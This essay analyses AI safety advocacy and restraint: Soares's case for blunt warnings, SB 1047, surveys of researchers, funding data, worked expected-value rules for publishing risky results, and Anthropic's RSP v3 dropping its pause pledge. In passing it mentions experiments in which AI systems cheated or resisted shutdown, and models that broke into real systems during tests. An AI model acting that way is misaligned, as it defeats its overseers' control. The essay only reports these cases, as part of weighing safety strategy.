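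The dinner proves little. Soares reports that people sometimes tell him elected officials are probably just saying what they think their supporters want to hear, and he isn't free to share all the details of such dinners. One critic also pointed out that the story is about which dangers an official will discuss and doesn't show whether a confident manner works better than a hesitant one.

### One veto, two lessons

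SB 1047 was a test of the views of Soares and a friend who had helped draft it. The bill required AI developers to be able to shut their models down, so Soares undersells it somewhat when he describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. During the drafting, he advised his friend and the other drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent this, but they didn't follow his advice. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Newsom vetoed it.

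The friend concluded that Soares had been wrong. In the friend's view, the bill had been slightly too controversial, and an even milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that the message had failed because politicians never understood what the bill was for. Cruz described regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors, as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares found this reaction natural, because people who truly expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

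Soares concedes that the veto fitted both views and so couldn't settle whether the bill was too bold or too timid. The passages Soares quotes from Cruz and Vance don't settle it either. Neither mentions California's SB 1047, so they show what the two politicians thought about AI regulation in general rather than about that bill.

Later events support the friend's view on the narrower question of what can pass. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill than SB 1047 from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The political climate had changed since SB 1047 failed, so the comparison is imperfect.

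Soares could accept this without giving up his argument. He remembers telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he admits that hindsight may have affected his memory. His friend may therefore have been trying to get a law passed, while Soares also wanted the bill to teach politicians what the danger was.

Soares rated SB 1047's actual effect on the debate as somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thought it had helped turn Cruz and Vance against regulation and led Newsom and Pelosi to settle into opposition too. In his view, it also implied that annual reports could largely solve the problem and that people who spoke openly of extinction wouldn't be taken seriously. A critic in the comments disagreed, and thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law. The critic couldn't see who would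 have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors that opposed the weak one would have had even more reason to fight it.

Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, aimed at extinction, and not just the same one with extra restrictions. He added that since Newsom vetoed the actual bill, one could argue that a different one would have had a better chance. That argument holds only in hindsight, because the drafters didn't know the milder bill would fail.

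Another participant agreed with Soares that the bill should have been stronger and clearer, but thought such a bill was politically impossible, so it would have been better to propose nothing. This is a real argument for staying out of policy, but it depends on the bill having done the harm that Soares attributes to it. If SB 1047 did little to shape the views of Cruz and Vance, its supporters mostly lost time when it failed.

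### Who praised the book

Soares's best evidence comes from the months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, when he and Yudkowsky sent advance copies to people outside the AI safety community and asked for endorsements. The book is as blunt as its title, so the replies gave some indication of how outsiders respond to a warning that hasn't been softened.

| Whom they approached | Response |
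|---|---|
| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Some said they don't endorse books, and many of these offered an interview instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined, some gave private praise, and no member of Congress had endorsed it publicly |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise, and one had no time |
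| People to whom they had a distant personal connection | Most endorsed it |

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave the book qualified praise. He doubted that AI's current course would lead to extinction, but conceded that this might be a failure of imagination and called for prudent precautions. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, was among those who recommended the book.

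Seven is a very small sample. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random from everyone in national security, five favourable answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent. He didn't pick them at random, and authors naturally approach people who might say yes. One reader thought the endorsements had probably been chosen for their strength and found it hard to conclude much from them. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone involved with the book wrote that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the authors had shown only the very best, because praise like this is usually impossible to find. That is a fair point against the view that every respectable person considers the idea absurd, but it doesn't show what most officials think.

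The officials with the most to lose by praising the book said the least about it. A retired official risks little, whereas a member of Congress has to face opponents, donors and voters. Soares takes this pattern to mean that elected officials privately agree and are waiting for others to speak first, but it could also mean that they were being polite to an author.

The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. The friend still wasn't sure that the bill should have been bolder, because success in 2025 doesn't show that bluntness would have worked in 2023. The commenter who had struggled to print the word "extinction" agreed, writing that pushing too far had been counterproductive in 2023, but that by 2025 honesty no longer conflicted with effectiveness.

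A critic attributed nearly all of the change to better AI, which made officials more receptive regardless of what advocates told them. Soares thought this explained only part of the change. Congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and the dinner took place before DeepSeek's rise. He also credited experiments in which AI systems cheated or resisted being shut down, and blunt advocates who had spent two years showing such results to Congress. If he is right about those advocates, people who waited for a better moment were relying on others to bring it about.

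### Confidence and its limits

The first version of Soares's post advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". Buck Shlegeris replied that it is generally a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid or doesn't know how many people disagree. They may also feel less free to ask why anyone would believe it. Shlegeris tries to signal which claims are easier to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what belongs to them. He said one of his own talks had gone wrong in this way because he hadn't made clear that he hoped the audience would argue with him.

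Soares accepted most of this and changed the sentence. The published version advises people to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key points are, and he said that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. His underlying complaint was that when an official asks how bad things look, people in AI safety convey their disagreement over whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent or more than 90, and forget that nearly all of them consider the situation reckless.

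Shlegeris was sceptical, because he knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for this reason. Other participants thought it mattered more that many people in AI safety work at AI companies, or that they worry about sounding unpalatable. These explanations call for different remedies. Someone confused about what they agree on can prepare a clearer answer, while an employee protecting their relationship with their company may need to let somebody else speak to officials.

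People can also have an honest reason to avoid the plainest slogan. A participant who put the risk nearer 25 percent said they couldn't simply tell officials that AI development should stop, because a movement to stop it might make many possible futures much worse. They compared this to leftists in Iran who confidently declared that the Shah's rule had to end and did not foresee what would replace it. Someone answered that people with such doubts often end up telling outsiders that stopping would be naive, without adding that they would stop if they could find a good way to do it. The first participant admitted to having made this mistake and resolved to add that more often.

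This exchange suggests a workable compromise, in which a person tells an official that companies are taking an unacceptable risk but admits to not yet knowing which law would reduce it. Both statements may be true, and both are important for the official to hear.

People also sound evasive when they argue that a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. Listeners constantly hear such arguments from salesmen and cranks, and many have learned to ignore them. Soares objects when people who consider the danger substantial speak as if it were remote. This makes them sound less extreme, but it replaces a claim listeners might take seriously with one they have good reason to distrust.

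### What the public responds to

Campaigners face the same choice as lobbyists. A newcomer to the discussion under Soares's post suggested starting with problems people can already see, such as lost jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power. The commenter thought a few victories on those issues would make people more willing to listen to warnings about extinction, while repeated dire predictions would leave them terrified or numb.

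Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, once believed this too. The campaigner hoped that people who joined for other reasons would eventually accept the argument about extinction, as many vegans who start out worried about the environment come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI to share its material with the group's roughly 80,000 members, but nobody responded. Its media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now thinks extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested that DeepMind had broken a safety commitment, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a main reason to care.

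Here, at least, someone tried the milder approach and reported that it failed. But PauseAI had no comparison group. Artists may have ignored the material because it came from an unfamiliar organisation, or because they wanted payment for their work, which a pause in AI development didn't offer. The experience is evidence against using one issue to recruit for another, but weaker evidence about whether an official who cares about copyright would help pass a useful law.

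One commenter cited a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction and 12 percent disagreed. But agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort, and many people who agree may never think about the subject again. The same commenter said that advocates can fail by speaking boldly and losing the argument, or by speaking so carefully that the argument never takes place, and thought the second was the bigger danger in 2025.

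Another reader asked for rigorous research into which messages work on which audiences. Researchers could randomly assign legislators to hear either a blunt warning or a moderate one, then count how many agree to a second meeting. Congress is too small for this to work well. If the moderate warning got a second meeting from 30 percent of offices and the blunt one from 40 percent, researchers would need about 710 offices to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and Congress has only 535 voting members. State legislatures would be more suitable because they have more than 7,000 members in total, and they have passed AI laws that Congress has not.

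## How widespread the restraint is

The best-known accounts of restraint come from a small number of people, such as MIRI's researchers, a few grantmakers and the drafters of one California bill. These accounts show that fear of harm has changed what some people do, but not how many others it has affected. Surveys, headcounts and spending figures cover far more people, but they mostly miss those who considered a project and gave it up.

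### What alignment researchers told a survey

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results of a spring 2024 survey by AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. It covers the answers of about 125 researchers, perhaps a quarter of the technical field at the time. On a five-point scale, respondents generally disagreed with the statement "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". They also tended to reject the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals.

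More than 60 percent of the same researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, but they did not generally think this obliged them to avoid every project that might speed it up. AE Studio interpreted this to mean that they expected capabilities research to advance rapidly whatever they did, which would make their own contribution to it small.

The survey also asked people to predict what other alignment researchers would say. They wrongly expected their colleagues to see the two kinds of work as incompatible. This mistake may matter more than the main result, because a junior researcher who sees nothing wrong with a project might still drop it for fear of disapproval from colleagues who also see nothing wrong with it. A norm can survive this way after most people have stopped believing in it, as long as they don't find out what the others think.

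The result is weaker evidence against paralysis than it looks. "Some probability" is a very strict standard, since almost any project has some probability of helping capabilities. Someone could reject the statement and still abandon any project with a 5 percent chance of helping capabilities. The statement was also about what people should do, and respondents may not act on their answers. AE Studio sought people already doing alignment research, so anyone who had left the field for fear of doing harm was unlikely to take part.

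AE Studio recruited its survey respondents through forum posts. One reader, who quit the questionnaire partway through, suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior and not much involved in the field. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer account of the survey, answers most of this objection: about 80 percent of the alignment sample had funding for their work, and 18 percent led or helped to lead an organisation. Two respondents also found the questions about capabilities unclear.

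People don't always answer such surveys candidly. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled feeling uneasy about giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey of researchers. They had also noticed that they unintentionally gave unusually low estimates of the chance of transformative AI within ten years when talking to people who might be put off by high numbers. If people adjust their answers without noticing, a survey about whether they hold back will also miss some of it.

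No later survey seems to have repeated AE Studio's question. AI safety leaders surveyed at a summit on existential security in February 2026 ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. This differs sharply from the attitude that kept the community out of politics before 2022, but leaders can call something a priority without being willing to take the risks it involves.

### A field that has grown quickly

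The AI safety community has grown since 2022, which suggests that fear has not paralysed it. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Of the roughly 70 technical groups on his list, 44 began in 2022 or later.

The figures are rough. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Some of the apparent growth comes from finding groups the earlier count had missed. One commenter noticed that he kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the 2025 total might be too low by a third to a half. Another thought the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, against 21 percent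 for technical safety researchers. If so, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the people working on AI.

By one automated count, the number of safety papers accepted each year at major AI conferences rose more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2026, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Some researchers still withhold results, but MIRI's policy of secrecy by default did not spread to the whole field.

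Researchers' choice of topics is better evidence of how widespread the restraint is than the totals are. Interpretability is one of the subjects that worried people wanted researchers to handle discreetly, yet the groups McAleese lists under it employ about 120 people, a fifth of the technical field. This figure is somewhat inflated because he puts all of Anthropic's safety researchers in that category. Another hundred or so people work at organisations that test what models can do. About eight remain in active groups working on agent foundations, the kind of abstract theory that MIRI used to pursue. If most researchers chose their topics out of fear of helping capabilities, they would probably have avoided interpretability and model testing.

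Funders have also paid for work that they thought might speed up AI. In 2023, a team at Open Philanthropy planned to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. The person in charge expected this to shorten AI timelines and surveyed others on whether it would be harmful. About 37 percent of respondents felt torn or thought the question was complicated. The team went ahead with two requests for proposals.

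The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has since increased its funding for this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists general support grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch measures trends in AI capabilities, and the founders of Mechanize came from there, so a funder ruled by fear of capabilities externalities would have had an obvious reason to stop funding Epoch.

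### Work that never began

The field could have grown this much despite a great deal of restraint. Suppose that fear of harm has always kept out one in three of the people who would otherwise have worked on AI safety. Without that fear, the field would have had 600 people in 2022 and 1,650 in 2025, instead of 400 and 1,100. It would have grown by a factor of 2.75 either way, so nobody could detect the missing third from the growth rate. A change in the amount of restraint would affect the growth rate, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from that of a change in funding or public interest.

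Totals can also hide the loss of particular projects. If a hundred people start cautious projects and two abandon ambitious ones, the headcount rises by a hundred. Nobody knows whether the field is better off, because that depends on what the two would have achieved.

Abandoned projects leave a few traces. Funders have records of applications founders withdrew, and fellowship programmes know which participants changed subject. But people reconstruct their motives afterwards, and "I was afraid it would do harm" sounds better than "I wasn't sure I could do it". It would be more reliable to ask a few hundred researchers to record each time they drop an idea, and why. They could do this without describing the idea, which matters if it really is dangerous.

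### People who say they held back

The most direct evidence so far is what people say about themselves. The LessWrong moderator who featured Soares's essay on courage wrote that they had sometimes been more cautious about stating their views than they now wished. They said the community's messages of caution had contributed significantly to this, and that such an essay would have helped them earlier.

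In 2026, the head of a French think tank on AI safety described two cases of this restraint. His organisation had removed the page about risks from its website because someone persuaded him that this would make it look more institutional. He later called the removal an error. In the other case, about ten groups prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, but the final text named no specific risk because its drafters worried that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. After two weeks of hesitation, he declined to sign, and his group sent its own.

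He believed that nearly every think tank whose staff spoke freely to him about extinction obscured the subject in public. He also cited the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, fewer than 1 percent of which discussed extinction or a similar catastrophe. A reader who used an AI model to check the submissions found that 7 percent raised the milder concern that people might lose control of AI. But most of the organisations that wrote to the UN have no connection to the AI safety community, and many presumably left out extinction because they don't expect it. The letter from the ten groups is better evidence, since he knew what its authors thought.

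These people chose to come forward, which makes them a poor guide to how common their experience is. Someone who regrets keeping quiet has more reason to write about it than someone who is glad they did, especially under an essay that praises speaking up. But other cases go unreported, because people who are still afraid to state their views won't announce that they are hiding them, and those who left the field no longer read its forums. Testimony can show that a kind of restraint exists and how it works, but a hundred more such statements wouldn't show whether it affects 5 percent of people or half.

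### Three researchers for every advocate

Critics who think the community neglects politics often cite an estimate that the United States has more than three AI governance researchers for every advocate. The estimate comes from *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series by the director of the Center for AI Policy. He used websites and some LinkedIn searches to sort the staff of organisations he knew by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. His totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one.

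He left out government employees, most academics and students, people who work on technical alignment, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise money. Some of his other choices affect the result more:

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Add the ten staff of his own organisation, all as advocates | 3.1 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups whose work may apply to the US | 4.8 |
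| Assume researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness | 2.8 |

He didn't publish the list of names, because many of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile and he thought a quarrel about privacy would distract from his argument. He offered to show it to people with a specific concern, but most readers have to trust the sorting of someone who was asking donors to pay for more advocacy. McAleese's worldwide list gives a partial check, and advocates are a minority there too. It has about 160 people in non-technical research organisations, about 80 in advocacy organisations and about 220 under "governance", which includes regulators, think tanks and at least one group that lobbies.

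The director argues that advocates are too small a minority. He compares them to carpenters, and compares researchers to surveyors. One surveyor can greatly help a thousand carpenters, but a team with one carpenter and five surveyors will build very few houses. The comparison assumes that the plans are already good enough to build from. He thinks they are, and says that even a rough safety law would be a major improvement on having almost none. Someone who fears that a badly written law could last for decades will want more researchers.

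The ratio also doesn't show motive. The director blames the shortage of advocates partly on funders, whose staff come mostly from academic research and who judge applications too informally. Neither of these causes is a fear of doing harm. But he also answers three arguments for delaying advocacy, one of which is about harm: nobody can yet be sure which policies would help. The other two are that the community hasn't learned how to campaign and that it lacks experienced politicians.

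Doubt about which policies would help did influence at least one important funder. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development was good or bad. Two years later he published a list of policies that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. This doubt therefore probably explains the community's early absence from politics better than it explains the shortage of advocates in 2025.

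### Other reasons for the same pattern

Many people in AI safety prefer research. They trained as computer scientists or mathematicians, their peers admire a clever paper more than a productive meeting, and the usual route into the field reinforces these preferences. Fellowship programmes expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and they mostly select for research ability. Far fewer programmes train people for policy work, let alone lobbying. Recruiting this way would leave the community with too few advocates even if nobody in it feared doing harm.

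American tax law, which makes lobbying groups harder to fund, would have a similar effect. So would self-protection, as some organisations keep a low profile to avoid attacks from hostile politicians such as Senator Cruz. To outsiders this looks the same as fear of setting back the cause, and staff may not always know which motive is keeping them quiet.

Lack of money is a less convincing explanation than it used to be. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) found that grants from effective altruist funders had been falling since FTX collapsed in 2022, although data added later changed some of its conclusions. Funding for AI safety in particular has risen fast since then. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and its running total grew by another $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic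 Ventures planned to give $100 million that year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 percent of the roughly $34 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, or about $29 million, went to AI work.

The new money offers a rough test of whether advocacy received little because donors had little to give. If so, its share of grants should rise above the roughly 2.5 percent that a former CAIP employee guessed in 2025. If the share doesn't rise, lack of money was not the main obstacle, but that wouldn't prove donors were afraid of doing harm. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and people this busy may well give the extra money to research groups they already know.

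## Rules for deciding when to hold back

A researcher with a finished paper has to decide whether to publish it before there is better data on how common restraint is. The rules people can use for such decisions range from blanket bans to rough calculations, and each rule suits some people and misleads others.

### Fixed rules

The strictest rule is never to do anything that might advance AI. Few people defend it in that form. When Soares asked people to stop advancing capabilities, he exempted advances that come as an unwanted side effect of alignment research. Zvi, whose advice appears in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, ranks activities by how much they speed up AI. He thinks spreading excitement about AI does little harm unless the speaker has a large audience.

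A ban on work whose main purpose is to advance AI suits someone who has a job offer from an AI company but no particular plan for making AI safer. There is little safety benefit to weigh, and when the salary is high, a firm rule is harder to argue away than an estimate of benefit and harm. A stricter ban on any work that advances AI would also stop a great deal of safety research, because so much of it advances AI as a side effect.

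The opposite rule is to ignore timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk from AI. This suits a student whose work is unlikely to change when dangerous AI arrives by more than an hour, but it is a bad rule for someone who goes on to found a leading company or invent an important training method. Such people often don't know at the start that their work will matter that much.

Byrnes weighs each case and considers this far better than any blanket policy. But the person doing the weighing usually wants a particular answer, out of ambition or fear of blame. Weighing works best when people write down their estimates and show them to someone with nothing to gain from the result.

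### Whether others would find it anyway

Another rule is to hold back only ideas that others would not soon find. Byrnes seems to do the reverse, since he keeps some ideas private because he expects others to discover them. The later others would find an idea, the greater both the harm and the benefit of publishing it now, so the expected date shows how much is at stake but not whether to publish.

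People can also confuse what others know with what others will publish. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that three AI companies privately use a method shouldn't assume that publishing it would change nothing, because smaller developers may not have it.

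### Asking other people

A person who can't consult the others able to act can still require a higher estimated benefit before acting when there are more of them. This rule works badly in a group that is already too cautious, or when only one team has the skills to act.

If there is time to consult others, deferring to a vote or a trusted outsider is more reliable than deciding alone, especially before an irreversible step. But voters may share the same mistake, and an outsider may have a stake in the answer. Describing a dangerous idea to a large group can also cause the harm the vote was meant to prevent.

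Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, contains a partial solution. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models and leaves out sensitive details. In some circumstances, it must show outside experts a nearly complete version. These reviewers publish their own comments, including on whether the omissions were reasonable, without revealing what Anthropic left out. In April, Anthropic (2026) changed the policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. An individual researcher could do something similar by showing the full paper to one person outside the project and asking whether each omission is justified.

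### Partial release, trials and influence

Sharing a result with only a few people makes sense when most of the benefit comes from a small, known set of readers. Anthropic plans to do this if its models become able to help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons. It would identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Selective sharing fails if a reader leaks the result, or if the people who most need it work for companies that would also use it to build stronger models.

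Delay suits a danger that fades with time, such as a security flaw that engineers can repair. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. If the attack stays impractical for some years, early disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. The case for delay would be stronger if anyone could exploit the flaw the next day.

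A reversible trial suits advocacy and new products better than research papers. A group can hold private meetings with ten legislators before it starts a public campaign, but it can't withdraw a method that thousands of people have downloaded. Bostrom and colleagues warn that reversible actions are still subject to a milder form of the unilateralist's curse. Undoing them takes resources, people who disagree may keep undoing each other's work, and the damage may come before anyone notices. Anthropic, for example, could have stopped its cybersecurity tests at any moment, but it didn't know that its models had broken into real systems.

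It also makes sense to worry less early in a career and more as one's influence grows. Checking for possible harm takes about the same effort for everyone, but it is worth much more when the decision could speed up AI by weeks. A student might spend an hour on the question, while the head of a large laboratory might pay a team to study it. This doesn't mean senior people should be more timid, since their work can do more good as well as more harm. The rule can work badly for a student who makes a rare discovery, or a manager who hasn't noticed how much influence they have gained. Taking on a large budget or gaining access to unreleased models is a good time to start checking more carefully.

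### Deciding whether to publish

As an illustration, suppose that delaying dangerous AI by a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Each day of delay would then lower it by 1/365 of a point, or about 0.003 points. Now suppose a team has a result that would speed AI up by one day, and there is a one-in-four chance that nobody else would have found it. Publishing would raise the chance of catastrophe by a quarter of that daily figure, or about 0.0007 points. Publishing a result that was certain to speed AI up by 90 days would raise it by about 0.25 points, 360 times as much.

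Suppose also that publishing the paper has a 1-in-200 chance of solving a safety problem that accounts for 1 point of risk. The expected benefit is then 0.005 points, so the team should publish the one-day result. It should still publish if nobody else would ever have found the result, which raises the expected harm to 0.0027 points. It should also publish if a year's delay would reduce risk by 5 points instead of 1, which raises the original expected harm to 0.0034 points.

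The size of the speedup could change the answer much more easily, because it might be anything from a few minutes to several months. If the other figures stay the same, publishing does net harm when the expected speedup is more than about a week.

Suppose two of the paper's authors agree that the speedup will probably be one day but disagree about the chance that the method will become standard and bring AI forward by 90 days. One estimates 3 percent and the other 10 percent. The table shows the net benefit of each choice in percentage points, assuming that sharing the paper with selected researchers keeps 60 percent of the benefit and does a tenth of the harm.

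| Chance of a 90-day speedup | Publish | Share with selected researchers | Keep private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.0043 | +0.0029 | 0 |
| 3% | +0.0025 | +0.0027 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0018 | +0.0023 | 0 |

The choice between publishing the paper and keeping it private changes at about 7 percent. Both authors think a large speedup is unlikely, and neither can show that the other is wrong. They can still agree to share the paper with selected researchers, as long as those researchers are as unlikely to leak it as assumed.

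The decision also depends on the estimated benefit. If the paper has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of solving the safety problem, the team should withhold even the one-day result. People who value delay more highly may also reach a different answer. If a year is worth 10 points, the one-day result does about 0.007 points of harm, which is more than the benefit. But people often want the delay so that safety researchers have more time. If they also consider safety research ten times as valuable, the benefit grows tenfold too, and the team should publish.

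### Choosing between two grants

A funder can afford either a bold advocacy project or a safe research grant. The figures are again illustrative. The research has an even chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 points and can't do harm, so on average it lowers the risk by 0.01 points.

The advocates want a strong law that would lower the risk by 0.5 points, but a backlash would raise it by 0.4. If they are skilled, they have a 10 percent chance of winning the law and a 5 percent chance of provoking the backlash, so on average the project lowers the risk by 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 points. If they are clumsy, the chances are 2 percent and 15 percent, and on average the project raises the risk by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05 points.

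Funding the research when the advocates are skilled loses 0.02 points, while funding the advocates when they are clumsy loses 0.06. Because the second mistake loses three times as much, the funder should choose the advocates only if it is more than 75 percent sure that they are skilled.

That threshold depends on whether the research would be funded anyway. If another funder would pay for it, the money adds nothing to it. A wrong refusal then loses 0.03 points, a wrong approval loses 0.05, and the threshold falls to about 63 percent. A funder that is 70 percent sure would therefore change its decision. A funder that counted only the damage a bad campaign might do would miss this.

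The funder could also find out more by calling the congressional offices the advocates have met. Suppose it is 60 percent sure that the advocates are skilled, and the calls would give the right answer four times in five. Funding the advocates after a good report and the research after a bad one is worth about 0.015 points on average, compared with 0.010 for always funding the research. The calls add about half as much value as the research grant, and they cost far less.

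### Holding back alone and together

When one person or company holds back, others may do the work instead, which is more likely in crowded capabilities work than in neglected safety work. Competition between companies also limits how much one company's pause delays AI. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and A stops for six months while B continues at its usual pace. B reaches A's position after two months, so the most advanced AI arrives at most two months later, and A ends up four months behind. If only B stops, the most advanced AI isn't delayed. If both stop for six months, and nobody else is close behind, the delay is the full six months.

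According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei thinks that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If so, one American company can gain at most a few months by stopping alone. All of them together could gain perhaps six to twelve months before they needed China to join. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, adds that a company that pauses alone will fall further behind as AI does more of the research, because a rival could complete several months' work during a one-month pause.

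In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

But one company can still delay the most advanced AI by pausing, as long as the pause is shorter than its lead. Pausing also gives the company time to make its own model safer, and may show competitors and officials that slowing down is possible.

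### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that the company would pause even if other developers did not. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. The new policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

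Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons for the change. It said that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's stronger safeguards, and cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet meet the highest standard for protecting models from state hackers. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and turned some of the old policy's more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

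Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic had added protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unlikely to help novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time, and thought that if one company paused alone during it, outsiders would mostly see the pause as a false alarm.

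He also thought rigid promises can distort safety work. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models, and he worried that this had taken effort away from many smaller security improvements. In November 2026 the company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That fits his worry, although Amodei said AI tools were uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry.

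Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken a promise that had brought it trust. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Zvi thought that abandoning the pledge would make future agreements between companies and with governments harder to reach, and would encourage developers who wanted to go ahead regardless of the risk.

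Karnofsky may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, and Zvi may also be right that Anthropic should lose some trust for implying that it would pause alone. Habryka held both views. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Zvi was glad that the company announced the change before it had to decide whether to pause.

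Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act, but that the company had been unlikely to pause under its old policy. They preferred that it state its limits honestly rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

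### Promises that depend on others

Anthropic's old pledge was never unconditional. Under the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation.

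Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it promises more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the default in that case has shifted from caution to going ahead.

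The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations, if its safeguards fall short:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay for as long as this takes or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It must then match their protections before going ahead.

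Neither covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

A conditional promise also depends on good evidence about other companies. Suppose Anthropic has three competitors and all of them have contained the risk. If it has an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence of this for each competitor, it has only a 34 percent chance of getting it for all three. About two times in three, the promise to match them wouldn't apply even though all three had contained the risk. Outside evaluators with access to every company could improve these odds. If the chance for each competitor were 95 percent, the chance for all three would be 86 percent.

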